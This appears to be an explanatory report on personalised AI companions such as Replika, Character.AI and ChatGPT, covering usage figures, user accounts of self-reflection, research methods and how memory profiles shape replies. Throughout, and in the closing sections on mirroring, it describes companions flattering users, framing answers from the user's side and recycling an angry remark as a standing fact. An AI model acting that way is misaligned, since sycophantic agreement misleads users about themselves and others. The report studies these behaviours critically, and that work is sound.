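# How personalised AI companions affect users' self-reflection, values and self-care

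## What is a personalised AI companion, and what could it change in its user?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship. The person may treat it as a friend, partner or mentor, or just tell it about their day. Some users say the relationship made them examine their lives. Others describe compulsive use they struggle to stop. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025), a study of young people in Britain, also notes that parents of young people who died by suicide have sued Character.AI, which runs a companion app, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

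Researchers disagree about which systems count as AI companions. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) includes only systems designed primarily for companionship, and Muldoon and Mullally define the term similarly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines it by what the system offers, whether friendship, mentorship, a family-like bond or romance. A broader definition, based on how a person uses the system, fits actual behaviour better. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed survey data from 467 active users of conversational AI and found that practical motives and companionship tended to occur together. A definition based on design purpose would exclude people who came to a general assistant for practical help and formed a bond with it.

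Dedicated companion apps have features that general assistants mostly lack. Replika, which grew out of its founder's attempt to recreate a dead friend's way of texting, lets users name their companion, choose its appearance and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. On Character.AI, users write characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. Nika AI, a smaller app, generates a journal entry in which the companion describes its supposed feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

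Even so, people use companions as assistants and assistants as companions. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. They found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. They also note that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for a time. There is also little technical reason to distinguish sharply between companions and assistants, because they increasingly run on the same software architectures (*A Life of Its Own*, 2026).

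### From ELIZA to language models

People confided in computer programs long before personalised AI companions existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, a program that imitated a Rogerian therapist, who typically turns a patient's statements into questions. ELIZA searched the typed sentence for a keyword, swapped "my" for "your", and fitted what was left into a stock phrase. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy, though the program contained nothing about unhappiness beyond the word. According to Futurism's *Your New Best Friend*, many people grew attached to ELIZA even though they knew it was a program, and their attachment disturbed Weizenbaum so much that he gave up the project and became a public opponent of advances in AI.

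Self-disclosure means telling another party personal things about oneself, and mirroring means giving back a user's own style, feelings, opinions or self-image. ELIZA's mirroring was very crude, but users still disclosed personal things to it. Believing that no person is listening may even make self-disclosure easier. Futurism describes a 2014 study of Ellie, an interviewing program with an animated face. People who believed that a program ran the interview showed more emotion, especially negative emotion, and reported less fear of disclosing than people who believed a human was behind it.

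A modern companion uses a large language model instead of a script like ELIZA's. The model has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. To produce a reply, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model takes as input: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and often stored notes about the user. The model then computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete.

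Personalisation is any process that makes an AI's replies depend on information about the particular user. The model itself does not normally change while someone talks to it, so much of personalisation depends on what goes into the context, including memory profiles, which are stored summaries of facts about the user. For example, a companion can bring up on Tuesday the job interview that its user was dreading on Monday only if Monday's conversation, or a note made from it, is in the context.

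A model that has only learned to continue text is poor at conversation, so developers adjust it through preference training. People, or a second model in their place, compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a model that scores replies. In the common version, if reply A has score *a* and reply B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

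This procedure rewards replies that raters like when they read them. The reward does not normally depend on whether a reply helped anyone a month later. When raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the training pushes the model towards sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts or the situation do not justify.

### How many people use them

There is no exact count of AI companion users. Muldoon and Mullally added up traffic estimates for 65 apps in Google's store and 20 in Apple's, and estimated that English-language companion apps had 68 million monthly and 16 million daily users in October 2025. The number of people is somewhat lower, because someone who uses two apps is counted twice. Sign-up totals overstate use even more. Figures collected by Manoli and colleagues show Replika growing from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, but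 Muldoon and Mullally put its active users at around 2 million. They also surveyed 1,160 people in the UK aged 18 to 24 and found that four in five had tried an AI companion, and about half of those were regular users.

Character.AI is the largest of the well-known apps and the least stable. Its then chief executive claimed more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the platform, according to the Chinese business report *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026). In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026).

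The sale that followed shows how much people had disclosed. The assets included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). In some of these chats, users told "therapist" characters about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A coalition of 42 attorneys general challenged the plan. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder offered more than $32 million for the platform and intends to keep it running, with adult users' histories intact but without the accounts of under-18s. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

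General assistants have far more users than companion apps, but only a small share of their messages are personal. ChatGPT now has over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report of December 2026. The best evidence on what people use it for is a year older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

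Although 1.9% is a small share, it comes to more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. To illustrate the scale with an invented rate, if one in a thousand of those messages led someone badly astray, that would be about 47,000 a day.

The 1.9% figure is also narrow. It is a share of messages, so it doesn't show what proportion of people ever use ChatGPT this way, or how heavily those who do rely on it. The classifier counted advice on health and self-care as practical guidance. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that "expressing", a broader category in the same research that includes personal reflection and play, made up 11% of use. None of these categories identifies companionship itself. For example, if a lonely man chatted with ChatGPT about cooking every evening, his messages would be counted under recipes.

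### What might change in the user

Self-reflection is examining one's own feelings, motives, conduct or aims to understand them. Rumination is dwelling repeatedly on distress without gaining new understanding or taking new action. The two can look identical from outside. Someone who spends an hour typing about a break-up may be doing either, depending on whether it leads to new understanding or action.

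Psychologists mostly measure rumination and reflection by questionnaire. The Rumination–Reflection Questionnaire, for instance, scores them separately. The Self-Reflection and Insight Scale distinguishes how much people examine themselves from how clearly they think they understand what they find. A companion could lead people to examine themselves more without changing how well they think they understand themselves. The insight score still relies on people's own opinion of their self-understanding, so a stricter test compares what they believe about themselves with how they behave or with what their friends observe.

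Values are lasting principles by which a person judges what matters. Believing that you owe your friends the truth is a value, whereas wanting to leave a party early is only a passing preference. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard measure, respondents read short descriptions of people who care about different things and rate how much each person resembles them. Researchers interested in moral judgement more often describe a dispute and ask participants who is in the wrong. If someone's answer changes right after a conversation with an AI, that is weak evidence that their values have changed, because the shift may disappear within a week.

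Researchers use "self-care" to mean what people do to maintain their own health, such as sleeping, resting, taking treatment and seeking help. In principle, it is easier to observe than self-reflection or values, because researchers can check what people report against a sleep tracker or a record of kept appointments, but in practice they often rely on the reports alone.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, and studies of companions measure it mostly through self-reported satisfaction, mood and loneliness. Manoli and colleagues, for example, asked users how depressed, lonely and anxious they had felt over the past week. A study's conclusions can depend heavily on which measure it uses. Sahandi and Banks sorted their respondents into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. The groups with deeper bonds reported that their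 need to feel connected was much better satisfied, but group membership was only weakly related to loneliness.

### What each kind of study can establish

If a survey of several thousand adults found that companion users were lonelier than everyone else, the cause could be that companions make people lonely or that lonely people seek out companions. In the second case, the gap could appear even if companions had no effect on loneliness or eased it a little. Researchers also can't simply assume that lonelier people are more likely to use companions and correct for that. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) presents the argument that people with unmet social needs are more open to an AI companion, but also the opposite argument, that people who are doing well socially feel freer to experiment with an unusual one.

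Interviews can show what the relationship is like for users and what they believe it did for them, and can reveal effects that researchers had not thought to include in a questionnaire. A woman might explain that she installed Replika after a divorce and has felt less lonely since. But she cannot know how lonely she would be without it, since people often recover somewhat in the months after a divorce anyway. Interviewees are also rarely typical. Manoli and colleagues recruited people who had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week, which excluded anyone who gave up after a few days.

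A one-time survey can show which things go together and, if the sample resembles the population, how common something is, but not which came first. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI meets immediate needs for connection but may not resolve a deeper disconnection from other people. The weak link they found with loneliness is consistent with that reading, but equally consistent with lonelier people forming closer bonds and then getting some relief from them, so that the two effects nearly cancel.

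Studies that follow the same people over time help show whether loneliness or AI companion use comes first. If loneliness in January predicts heavier use in March, but use in January does not predict loneliness in March, that supports the idea that lonely people seek out companions. However, something else, such as losing a job, may cause both, and researchers can adjust only for the causes they measured.

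A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people at random to use a companion or not. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, both in loneliness and in everything that nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the assignment. The meaning of that difference depends on the comparison group, since a companion may do better than no activity but no better than keeping a diary. Experiments also tend to be short, often enrol people who would never have chosen a companion, and cannot assign anyone to a two-year attachment. Averages can mislead too, because a finding of no effect on loneliness may hide the fact that some people became less lonely and others more so.

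Researchers can measure a model's behaviour quite precisely without human participants, for example by feeding it thousands of scripted conversations and counting how often it sides with the user. But they need a study with people to learn whether someone would believe the model's replies or act on them.

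## What have users said they learned about themselves?

Several years before Replika existed, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, saw how readily people warm to a chatbot. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda*, she describes working in Russia around 2012 on a bank whose customers would manage their accounts by text message. She visited provincial factory towns to talk to people who had tried the chatbot, which ran on a few if-then rules she had written herself. A woman who worked at a glass factory began to cry as she talked about it because, she said, no one really cared for her that much. Kuyda concluded that people were "unfortunately" ready for this kind of technology before it was ready for them to use.

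Eugenia Kuyda's company, Luka, was developing a chatbot for errands such as restaurant recommendations when a speeding car killed her closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, in Moscow in November 2015. She reread the thousands of messages they had exchanged since 2008 and, according to Sisto's *Chatting With the Dead*, asked his friends and relatives for theirs. She left out whatever was too personal and used the rest to make a bot that wrote the way he had. In Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016), Mazurenko's mother describes getting to know her son better by reading what he had thought about different subjects. What she learned about him may well have been true, since another user said the bot's phrases were his.

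Strangers who tried the bot wrote to Luka asking for a copy of someone they had lost or of themselves. Luka released Replika in March 2017 as a blank bot that would gradually learn to write like its user. The company hoped the copy would one day handle chores for the user, such as scheduling appointments, Quartz (2017) reported.

Kuyda told Futurism that early testers cared less about making a digital version of themselves than about confiding in it, so her engineers set out to make a bot that let people talk and asked good questions. They wrote scripts to draw people out, consulted a meditation teacher, and borrowed from pick-up artists' books and from cold reading, which magicians use to convince people that they know things about them. In *This Phone Bot Learns From You To Help You Cope With Loneliness*, Kuyda told Hale that the app was meant to be an AI friend that would help people understand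 themselves a little better and feel less lonely.

Her later claims are bolder. In an interview for Rödder's *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), she called Replika a therapist, friend and partner all in one. By then she had handed over the running of the company and stayed on as an adviser.

The change of purpose also changed what users could hope to learn about themselves. A copy might show them how they come across to others, much as a recording shows them how their voice sounds. A confidant gets them to talk, so any insight has to come from talking.

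### A better mood without a clearer self

Mike Murphy, a journalist at Quartz, used a test version of Replika for a few months in 2017 and found it to be both a copy of himself and a confidant. He hoped the app would make him self-aware enough to become a far better version of himself. He also suspected that building an AI copy of yourself while depressed was a terrible idea, like shopping for groceries when hungry. He began during a week when he was sleeping poorly and everything bothered him, and he decided to answer honestly because nothing seemed to matter anyway.

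The app offered a daily session with the same few questions: what he had done, what the best part of the day had been, what he was looking forward to tomorrow, and how he would rate his mood from 1 to 10. It also asked him larger questions, such as when he had been happiest and what his life would be like if he had pursued a different passion. At first he rated his days at around 4. After a while, as he described each day, he noticed that nothing particularly bad had happened, and his ratings went up. He found himself picking out the things that had gone well. Through answering the questions, and without the app ever advising it, he decided that he should take each day as it came and deal with one problem before worrying about the next. Therapists later told him that they often give patients similar advice.

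WBEZ's *Talking to Myself*, a short radio notice about Murphy's story, calls this a breakthrough. But Murphy ended by writing that he felt he knew "what makes me me" less than when he started. He wondered whether he could only be defined in relation to other people, and whether there was any "pure me."

Much of this was due to the copy. Murphy worried that it was far more depressed than he was, and that the bad start had tainted it. It also replied to a colleague the same way it replied to a friend of several decades, which Murphy would never have done. Before Murphy began, the writer Brian Christian had asked him how open he was in everyday life about his fears and motives. If a man tells a bot about regrets he would never mention at work, and the bot repeats them to everyone, it is a poor likeness of him even though all its facts are true.

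Murphy reported that his mood improved but that he felt he knew himself less well. Even the improvement is hard to credit to Replika, because bad weeks tend to pass, and anyone who starts rating their days during one will probably give higher ratings later. He may also have started to judge his days by a different standard, having got into the habit of asking whether anything had really gone wrong. That habit could be worth having, but he could have acquired it without seeing his own character any more accurately.

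Murphy's loss of certainty can also be read in two ways. He may have come to know himself less well, or he may have learned that he behaves differently with different people and mistaken this for a loss of self-knowledge. Giving up a tidy but false picture of oneself can feel like a loss even though it is a gain. His article doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

### When the app asks a question

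Murphy's limited progress came from answering questions, and Kuyda described a similar experience. Her Replika asked which day she would like to live again. She remembered the end of a holiday in Spain with Mazurenko and two other friends. They talked outdoors all night, fell asleep there and woke in the rain at sunrise, and she felt that she had a family. The memory explains a lot about what she wanted from Replika, since she told Murphy she was trying to replicate what her friends gave her.

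A question can bring back a memory even when the program asking it understands nothing, as ELIZA's users had found half a century earlier. A printed card with the same question might have reminded Kuyda too. The advantage of an app may be that it keeps asking. Few people would ask themselves every evening what the best part of their day had been, and even fewer have a friend who would ask them.

Stock questions don't suit everyone. Brooke Lim, a Replika user with a terminal illness, complained in a Facebook group that the app had asked her where she saw herself in five years. When she tried to answer such questions honestly, she got either links to a suicide hotline or replies that sounded glib. Other members complained that many different bots sent the same questions and answers. The script suited Murphy because his low mood was ordinary, but it didn't suit Lim's situation. Current language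 models can adapt a question to what the user has already told them, so this failure should be rarer now, as long as the illness is in the model's context when it replies.

Text conversations are also limited to what the user is able to type. Monica Cain, a counselling psychologist whom Murphy interviewed, said that many people have suppressed their anger so much that they go through life without knowing they are angry. She looks for signs of it in how they behave. Someone like that could sincerely answer "how are you feeling?" every day for a year and never mention anger.

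### Putting a feeling into words

Some users say they learned about themselves by explaining themselves. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people recruited through Reddit forums about AI companions. The participants came from at least eight countries and had used companions for four months to five years. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

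One man in the study said that talking to his companion had the effect of "sharpening my world views", because it let him articulate feelings he had about identity and ethics. This is plausible. A person may feel both that loyalty to friends comes first and that rules should apply to everyone equally, and only notice the conflict when trying to write the two beliefs down. But a sharper view isn't necessarily a more accurate account of what someone already believed. The man may have found words for an existing conviction or adopted a well-phrased sentence from the model, and the two would feel much the same to him.

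He also told the interviewers about a misunderstanding with his wife. He had been struggling to understand what was going on between them, so he described the situation to his companion, and came away feeling that he understood it and could address it. Because the companion had only his description of the marriage, it could have helped him see a missed signal in what he had written but could not have accounted for anything he left out.

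Another participant turned to a companion at two in the morning with anxieties that felt too repetitive to bring to friends. They said they needed to keep talking about a worry until it "gets out of my system". This could mean they had worked the problem through or had repeated the same thoughts until they were tired. The anxieties kept coming back, which is weak evidence of rumination, though people with chronic anxiety may need relief as much as insight.

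The most persuasive case in the study is a participant who used a therapy-style chat every day for six months to analyse their social interactions, and then deleted it. "I realized I can do it on my own," they said, comparing the experience to a successful therapy. Someone who had only come to depend on a companion would be unlikely to delete it, so the deletion is stronger evidence than a general statement about growth. The evidence would be stronger still if someone had checked whether the participant now reads social situations correctly.

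Cat Peterson, a 34-year-old mother of two in North Carolina, talked to her Replika for about an hour a day. She told Futurism that these conversations made her choose her words more carefully and pay more attention to how they affected other people. Her claim is about her behaviour rather than her inner life, so people around her could confirm or deny it.

In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed 5,370 Reddit posts, along with comments, from 11 forums on subjects including companion apps, mental health and religion. One user, who had been emotionally numb and had trouble expressing empathy, wrote that opening up to characters on Character.AI had made them more aware of their emotions and helped them work through past problems. The same person warned of a real risk of slipping into delusion, and told others to think for themselves instead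 of letting an algorithm become their yes-man. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them, so little can be concluded from the exact wording.

People may find words more easily when they expect no judgement. Kouros and Papa (2024), in *Digital Mirrors*, explain this using the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre. People perform on a front stage, where an audience assesses them, and drop the performance backstage. Kouros and Papa place AI companions backstage. They base this on observation of online groups, a researcher's own use of Replika and similar apps, and interviews with only four people, aged 39 to 57, who all used Replika daily. One interviewee, John, called his companion a playground for his identity, where he could test things he was too cautious to try in real life. James liked being able to take back a message that had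 come out wrong, whereas a person would remember it even after an apology.

The theatre comparison doesn't fit everything they found. One user described playing a more confident and outgoing self for the AI, which sounds like another performance for an easier audience. That may have some value, since a shy man who rehearses being outgoing could discover that he enjoys it. But the safety that makes the rehearsal possible also removes some of the evidence he could learn from, such as a friend wincing at a joke. If James deletes the joke and tries another, he avoids an awkward moment but learns less about how he affects people.

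### Meeting one's own words again

Katt Roepke, a 19-year-old who worked in a bookshop café in Spokane, Washington, told Futurism that her Replika, Jasper, had "made me discover that the world is not out to get you". She talked to it for almost two hours a day and told it things that she kept from her family and her boyfriend. She once sent it a long, angry message about a coworker who, she believed, had deliberately got a customer's drink order wrong to make her look bad. Jasper replied by asking whether she had tried praying for the coworker. Roepke was amazed, because she had mentioned a few weeks earlier that she prayed fairly regularly. She prayed for the coworker and then stopped worrying about the incident.

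The advice worked because it fit her own life. The app may have stored a note that she prayed and used it when she described a quarrel, or it may have made a stock suggestion that happened to suit her. Cold reading relies on this kind of luck, since people find personal meaning in general remarks and forget the ones that don't apply. Roepke's relief was real in either case, and giving up a grudge may have been good for her. It is less clear whether she discovered anything. She still thought the coworker might dislike her, and she could not find out by praying whether the coworker had spoiled the order on purpose.

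Some users set up such reminders deliberately. One Reddit user in Huang and colleagues' study had become so absorbed in chatting that it affected their work. They noticed that the AI mostly reflected what they put into it, so they began telling it that they needed to get back to work, and its replies then reinforced that aim. They eventually used a favourite character as an accountability partner, but stressed that this worked only because they had set the limits themselves.

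Michelle Huang, an artist in New York, took the idea further in 2022 by making a chatbot of her childhood self from diaries she had kept for more than ten years. In Business Insider's *I fed ChatGPT my childhood journal entries* (2022), she describes putting extracts from around 40 entries, written between the ages of 7 and 18, into GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released before ChatGPT. She and the press spoke of "training" the model, but from her description it seems that she pasted the extracts into the prompt and wrote lines for her present self, and the model wrote young Michelle's replies.

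Michelle Huang asked "young Michelle", a simulation of her younger self that GPT-3 produced from her diaries, whether freedom or love was more important. It chose love, because love can help people through any situation while freedom can sometimes be lonely. Huang told Adams (2022), in *How AI can connect you with your inner child*, that she had never answered that question in her diaries, but that the reply hit her "in the heart". She thought the model had condensed it from years of entries about connection and kindness. That is possible, but GPT-3 was also trained on a vast amount of other people's writing, and it might have chosen love for almost any thoughtful girl's diary. Huang could have tested this by asking the same question with somebody else's diary in the context, or with no diary.

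Her choice of extracts mattered too. In her original social media thread, preserved in Readwise's *i trained an ai chatbot on my childhood journal entries*, she says she picked passages she felt represented her personality and values at the time. An adult who remembers herself as a loving child will tend to pick loving passages, and the chatbot will then confirm the memory. Her report that the conversations reminded her of parts of herself she had forgotten or buried has a firmer basis, because the diaries were a real record from the time. The chatbot may have made her more willing to return to the diaries, but rereading them could have corrected her memory without it.

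Several users describe a companion as a mirror. One of Kouros and Papa's participants said that it reflected parts of them that they had ignored or had not known existed. The researchers connect this with the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley's theory of the "looking-glass self", in which people form an idea of who they are by imagining how they appear to others. However, a companion relies mostly on the user's account of what happened, while other people have opinions of their own and have seen the person arrive late or lose their temper.

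A participant in Eom and Renner's study claimed that an AI was a more accurate mirror than a therapist because they could talk to it unfiltered for hours, but saw a therapist for only one hour every other week. The extra hours give a model more information, but they don't help if the user leaves out the same things every time. A therapist can also notice things the client didn't choose to share. As a possible remedy, Kuyda described to Rödder a version of Replika, then in testing, that could connect to a user's email, calendar, chats and purchases. Such records could in principle correct a user's self-image. For example, a man who thinks of himself as a devoted friend might learn that he had cancelled on the same person five times since spring. But he would have to give a company access to nearly everything he does, and he would learn of the cancellations only if the app brought up things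 he didn't want to hear.

### Praise and encouragement

Michelle Huang was moved most by the approval of a chatbot playing her younger self. When she asked her younger self whether she was happy with how things had turned out, the chatbot replied that young Michelle was proud of her and knew it had not been easy. Huang was in tears. She had been haunted for years by the question of whether her eight-year-old self would be proud of her, and as she read a similar message in a letter from the chatbot, she felt the spirals of rumination "melt away a little".

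She knew that the chatbot was not really her eight-year-old self, and described it as a hologram of who she had been. A language model continuing such a tender exchange was likely to write that it was proud of her, so the reply was poor evidence of what she would have thought at eight. It may still have helped her to stop asking a question that nobody could answer. For someone prone to rumination, that could be more useful than a correct answer.

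Leticia Stoc, a 23-year-old Dutch woman with autism, talked to her Replika most mornings and evenings during an internship in New Zealand, where she knew no one. She told Futurism that it had encouraged her to believe in herself, which helped her prepare to meet new people, and that the conversations helped her think before she acted. A friend from home noticed that she seemed more independent. This is a rare case in which someone other than the user saw a difference, although moving abroad alone might also explain it.

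One participant in Eom and Renner's study said that opening up to an AI had made them more confident and more eager for social contact. They could not say whether the cause was "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or the psychological work they had done with it. The cause might matter later, because someone who understands why they used to avoid people can use that understanding when a conversation goes badly, while someone who has only received repeated praise may find a cold reception hard to explain.

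Users can also learn about themselves when a companion's affection falls short. Benjamin Shearer, a 37-year-old single father in Florida, had a Replika that told him every day that she loved him and asked about his day. Mainly, this showed him that he wanted a romantic relationship with a real person. He worked this out from his own reaction, not from anything the app told him. He wrote to Futurism that the app was trying to fill a void he had denied for quite a while. His realisation gave him something definite to act on, which most of these stories don't offer.

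Huang and colleagues discuss a post by a Christian who had a similar experience. When prayers about anxiety or relationships seemed to go unanswered, this person asked ChatGPT for faith-based guidance and found that it helped. Its helpfulness worried them, because they noticed from their own habits that they were starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God.

Other people in the religious forums asked AI questions whose answers did not depend on their feelings. A Buddhist with no acceptable teacher nearby approved of using AI to translate and make sense of the Heart Sutra, a central Buddhist text, because they thought it was better than nothing. Another user tried what they called logical experiments about various religions with ChatGPT. They came away convinced that Islam was contradictory and felt that ChatGPT was confirming their own conclusions. Many forum members were suspicious of this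 sort of use. One warned that ChatGPT tells people what they want to hear and keeps reinforcing it, which might feel good but was the wrong way to approach a spiritual question.

Huang and colleagues also report that several commenters used AI to step back from their immediate emotional reactions and think more carefully about ethical questions. However, the posts they quote are mainly about scripture, religious rulings and the fear of relying on ChatGPT too much, and hardly any show someone reconsidering how they had treated another person.

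### Who gets to tell the story

Nearly everyone in these accounts had a reason to speak up, and people who soon stopped using a companion had little chance of being included. Futurism drew on dedicated Replika users, many of them from a closed fan group. Michelle Huang's thread went viral, which a thread about a dull chatbot conversation would not have done. Eom and Renner recruited on forums with names like "I Love My Replika" and "My Boyfriend Is AI", and accepted only people with repeated or sustained use.

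People who share these stories have chosen to come forward, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are. Suppose a thousand people try a companion and twenty learn something important about themselves. A reporter who asks for stories in a fan group could fill an article with those twenty, and the article might look the same if there were five hundred. Critics select themselves too, since a Reddit thread about giving up chatbots will attract people who regret using them.

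The researchers' aims limit what we can conclude from the interviews. Eom and Renner used the uses and gratifications approach, in which researchers study what people get from a medium, in their own terms, and postpone judging whether it is good for them. They acknowledge that retrospective accounts cannot establish whether companions improve wellbeing or cause dependency. Kouros and Papa's evidence is harder to assess because they quote a Sarah, an Emily and a Linda alongside their interviewees. None of these names is among the four people they list, so readers cannot tell where those remarks came from.

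Self-reports are also weaker evidence about self-knowledge than about sleep, for example, because people have to rely on their self-knowledge to judge it. If a companion had persuaded Roepke of something false about herself, she would have described it to Futurism with the same conviction.

The stories are still useful. Lim's complaint alone shows that a companion's routine question can hurt a dying user, even if this rarely happens. Other people could also check some of the claims. For example, a researcher could ask Peterson's family how carefully she spoke before and after she started using Replika, ideally without telling them why.

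## How does a companion come to reflect its user's own views?

People can easily believe that a companion retrains itself on each user, becoming a different model from anyone else's after a year of conversation. Companies encourage this belief. Replika, for example, tells users that they "teach" their companion by upvoting and downvoting its messages, and that regular feedback helps it learn.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Most companion products use the same weights for every user, because training a separate copy for each of several million people would cost far more than adding a page of notes about each person to the context.

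Companies can still train models on users' conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. But this training produces a new version for everyone, and one person's chats are a tiny part of the training data.

A companion can come to reflect its user's views through five routes: the current conversation, a memory profile, a character description the user writes, fine-tuning on that user's messages, and preference training on many users' ratings. Only the last two change the model's weights, and preference training changes them for all users.

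### Style, feeling, opinion and self-image

Suppose a user named Ruth cooks dinner for her sister, who arrives forty minutes late. That night Ruth types to her companion, "my sister never respects me". The reply might mirror her style by using short sentences and no capitals, or her feeling by sounding hurt on her behalf. It might also mirror her opinion by agreeing that her sister is in the wrong, or her self-image by describing her as the generous one who gives more than she gets. A good friend could share Ruth's hurt and still doubt her account of her sister, so evidence that companions mirror feelings doesn't show that they mirror opinions.

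Researchers can vary a companion's language style by itself. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), 162 US adults each chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot whose style either stayed fixed or adapted to theirs turn by turn.

In ordinary use, companions seem to mirror users' emotions more than their style. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. An automated classifier scored each message for eight emotions. When a user's message scored higher on an emotion, the companion's next message tended to score higher on it too. But users were terse and swore a lot, while companions favoured words such as "smile", "love" and "smirk".

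Chu and colleagues' figures fit partial mirroring of users' emotions better than their conclusion that companions both track and amplify them. For each one-point rise in a user's anger score, the companion's rose by about 0.11, and for joy it rose by about 0.33. Amplification would require a rise of more than one point. The companions also scored higher on joy and lower on anger than the users overall, so Ruth's companion would probably reflect her anger in a milder form. The sample is unusual because people tend to post chats that were funny, shocking or touching. The models behind these chats are also several years old now.

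A companion can reflect a user's opinion without saying "I agree". Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, therefore distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's actions or self-image, such as telling Ruth that she was right to shout. Perspective sycophancy is excessive framing of information from the user's own viewpoint. For example, if Ruth asked why siblings fall out and the companion listed only ways that one sibling mistreats another, the answer would favour her side even though it didn't mention her.

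People seem to like an AI that resembles them. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* describes three experiments in which participants affiliated more with language models that mirrored their own psychological traits. The researchers created this resemblance by prompting the models, without retraining them.

### The conversation so far

A companion can most simply pick up its user's views from the current conversation. The software stores a transcript and adds it to the model's context, so everything Ruth has typed that evening can affect the next reply.

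Models have learned from human writing, where a reply usually accepts what the other person has just taken for granted. If Ruth asks about her sister, "Why does she treat me like this?", almost any direct answer accepts that her sister treats her badly. The companion's replies also become part of the context for its later answers. After ten exchanges, that context may contain Ruth's accusation, several expressions of sympathy and two theories about her sister's jealousy, but nothing from the sister.

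A model's context can hold a long history of conversation with a user. Jain and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks in a single continuous conversation, and sent the whole history to the model with every query. The students made 90 queries on average, and their conversations came to about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Some recent models accept more than a million tokens, so two weeks of such use would fill about 3% of their context.

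A detail can fit into the context and still not affect the reply. One Character.AI user complained that they had to write a summary every four messages because the character kept losing track of the plot. If the product has no memory, Ruth's remark no longer has any effect once she starts a new conversation.

### From a remark to a standing fact

A memory profile carries the remark further. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the usual procedure as three functions. From past conversations *D*, the system extracts a bank of notes:

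*M* = Extract(*D*)

When the user makes a new request *q*, the system retrieves the notes that seem related to it:

*R*(*q*) = Retrieve(*q*, *M*)

The model *G* then writes its answer *y* from the request and the retrieved notes together:

*y* = *G*(*q*, *R*(*q*))

*G* is the same model throughout. Two users who ask the same question get different answers because their notes differ.

Ruth does not see the extraction happen. A language model receives the transcript and an instruction to list anything worth keeping about the user. The transcript contains the late arrival, Ruth's remark, the companion's suggestion that traffic may have been to blame, and Ruth's grudging admission that her sister drove her to hospital in the spring. The model might reduce all this to one line: "User's sister does not respect her."

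The system stores the line, usually with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Seven weeks later, Ruth has made up with her sister and asks the companion who should give a reading at her wedding, without mentioning the dinner. The software turns her question into numbers too, matches it closely to a note about a close relative, and inserts that note above the question as background about her. The companion recommends an old friend, saying Ruth deserves someone who respects her.

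Nothing in that context shows that the line began as a complaint about a late dinner. Ruth said "never" in anger, to express how she felt that evening. Extraction turned the feeling into a general claim with no end date. The claim is also about her sister, although the system stores it among facts about Ruth. A note that Ruth was upset on 3 March because her sister came late would have been accurate and much less likely to spoil the wedding plans.

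Ruth may not recognise her own remark in the companion's advice. If she has forgotten making it, the advice will look like independent agreement with her view of her sister. If she then discusses the advice with the companion, the system may extract another note, that she has doubts about involving her sister in the wedding, and her one bad evening will look like two separate pieces of evidence.

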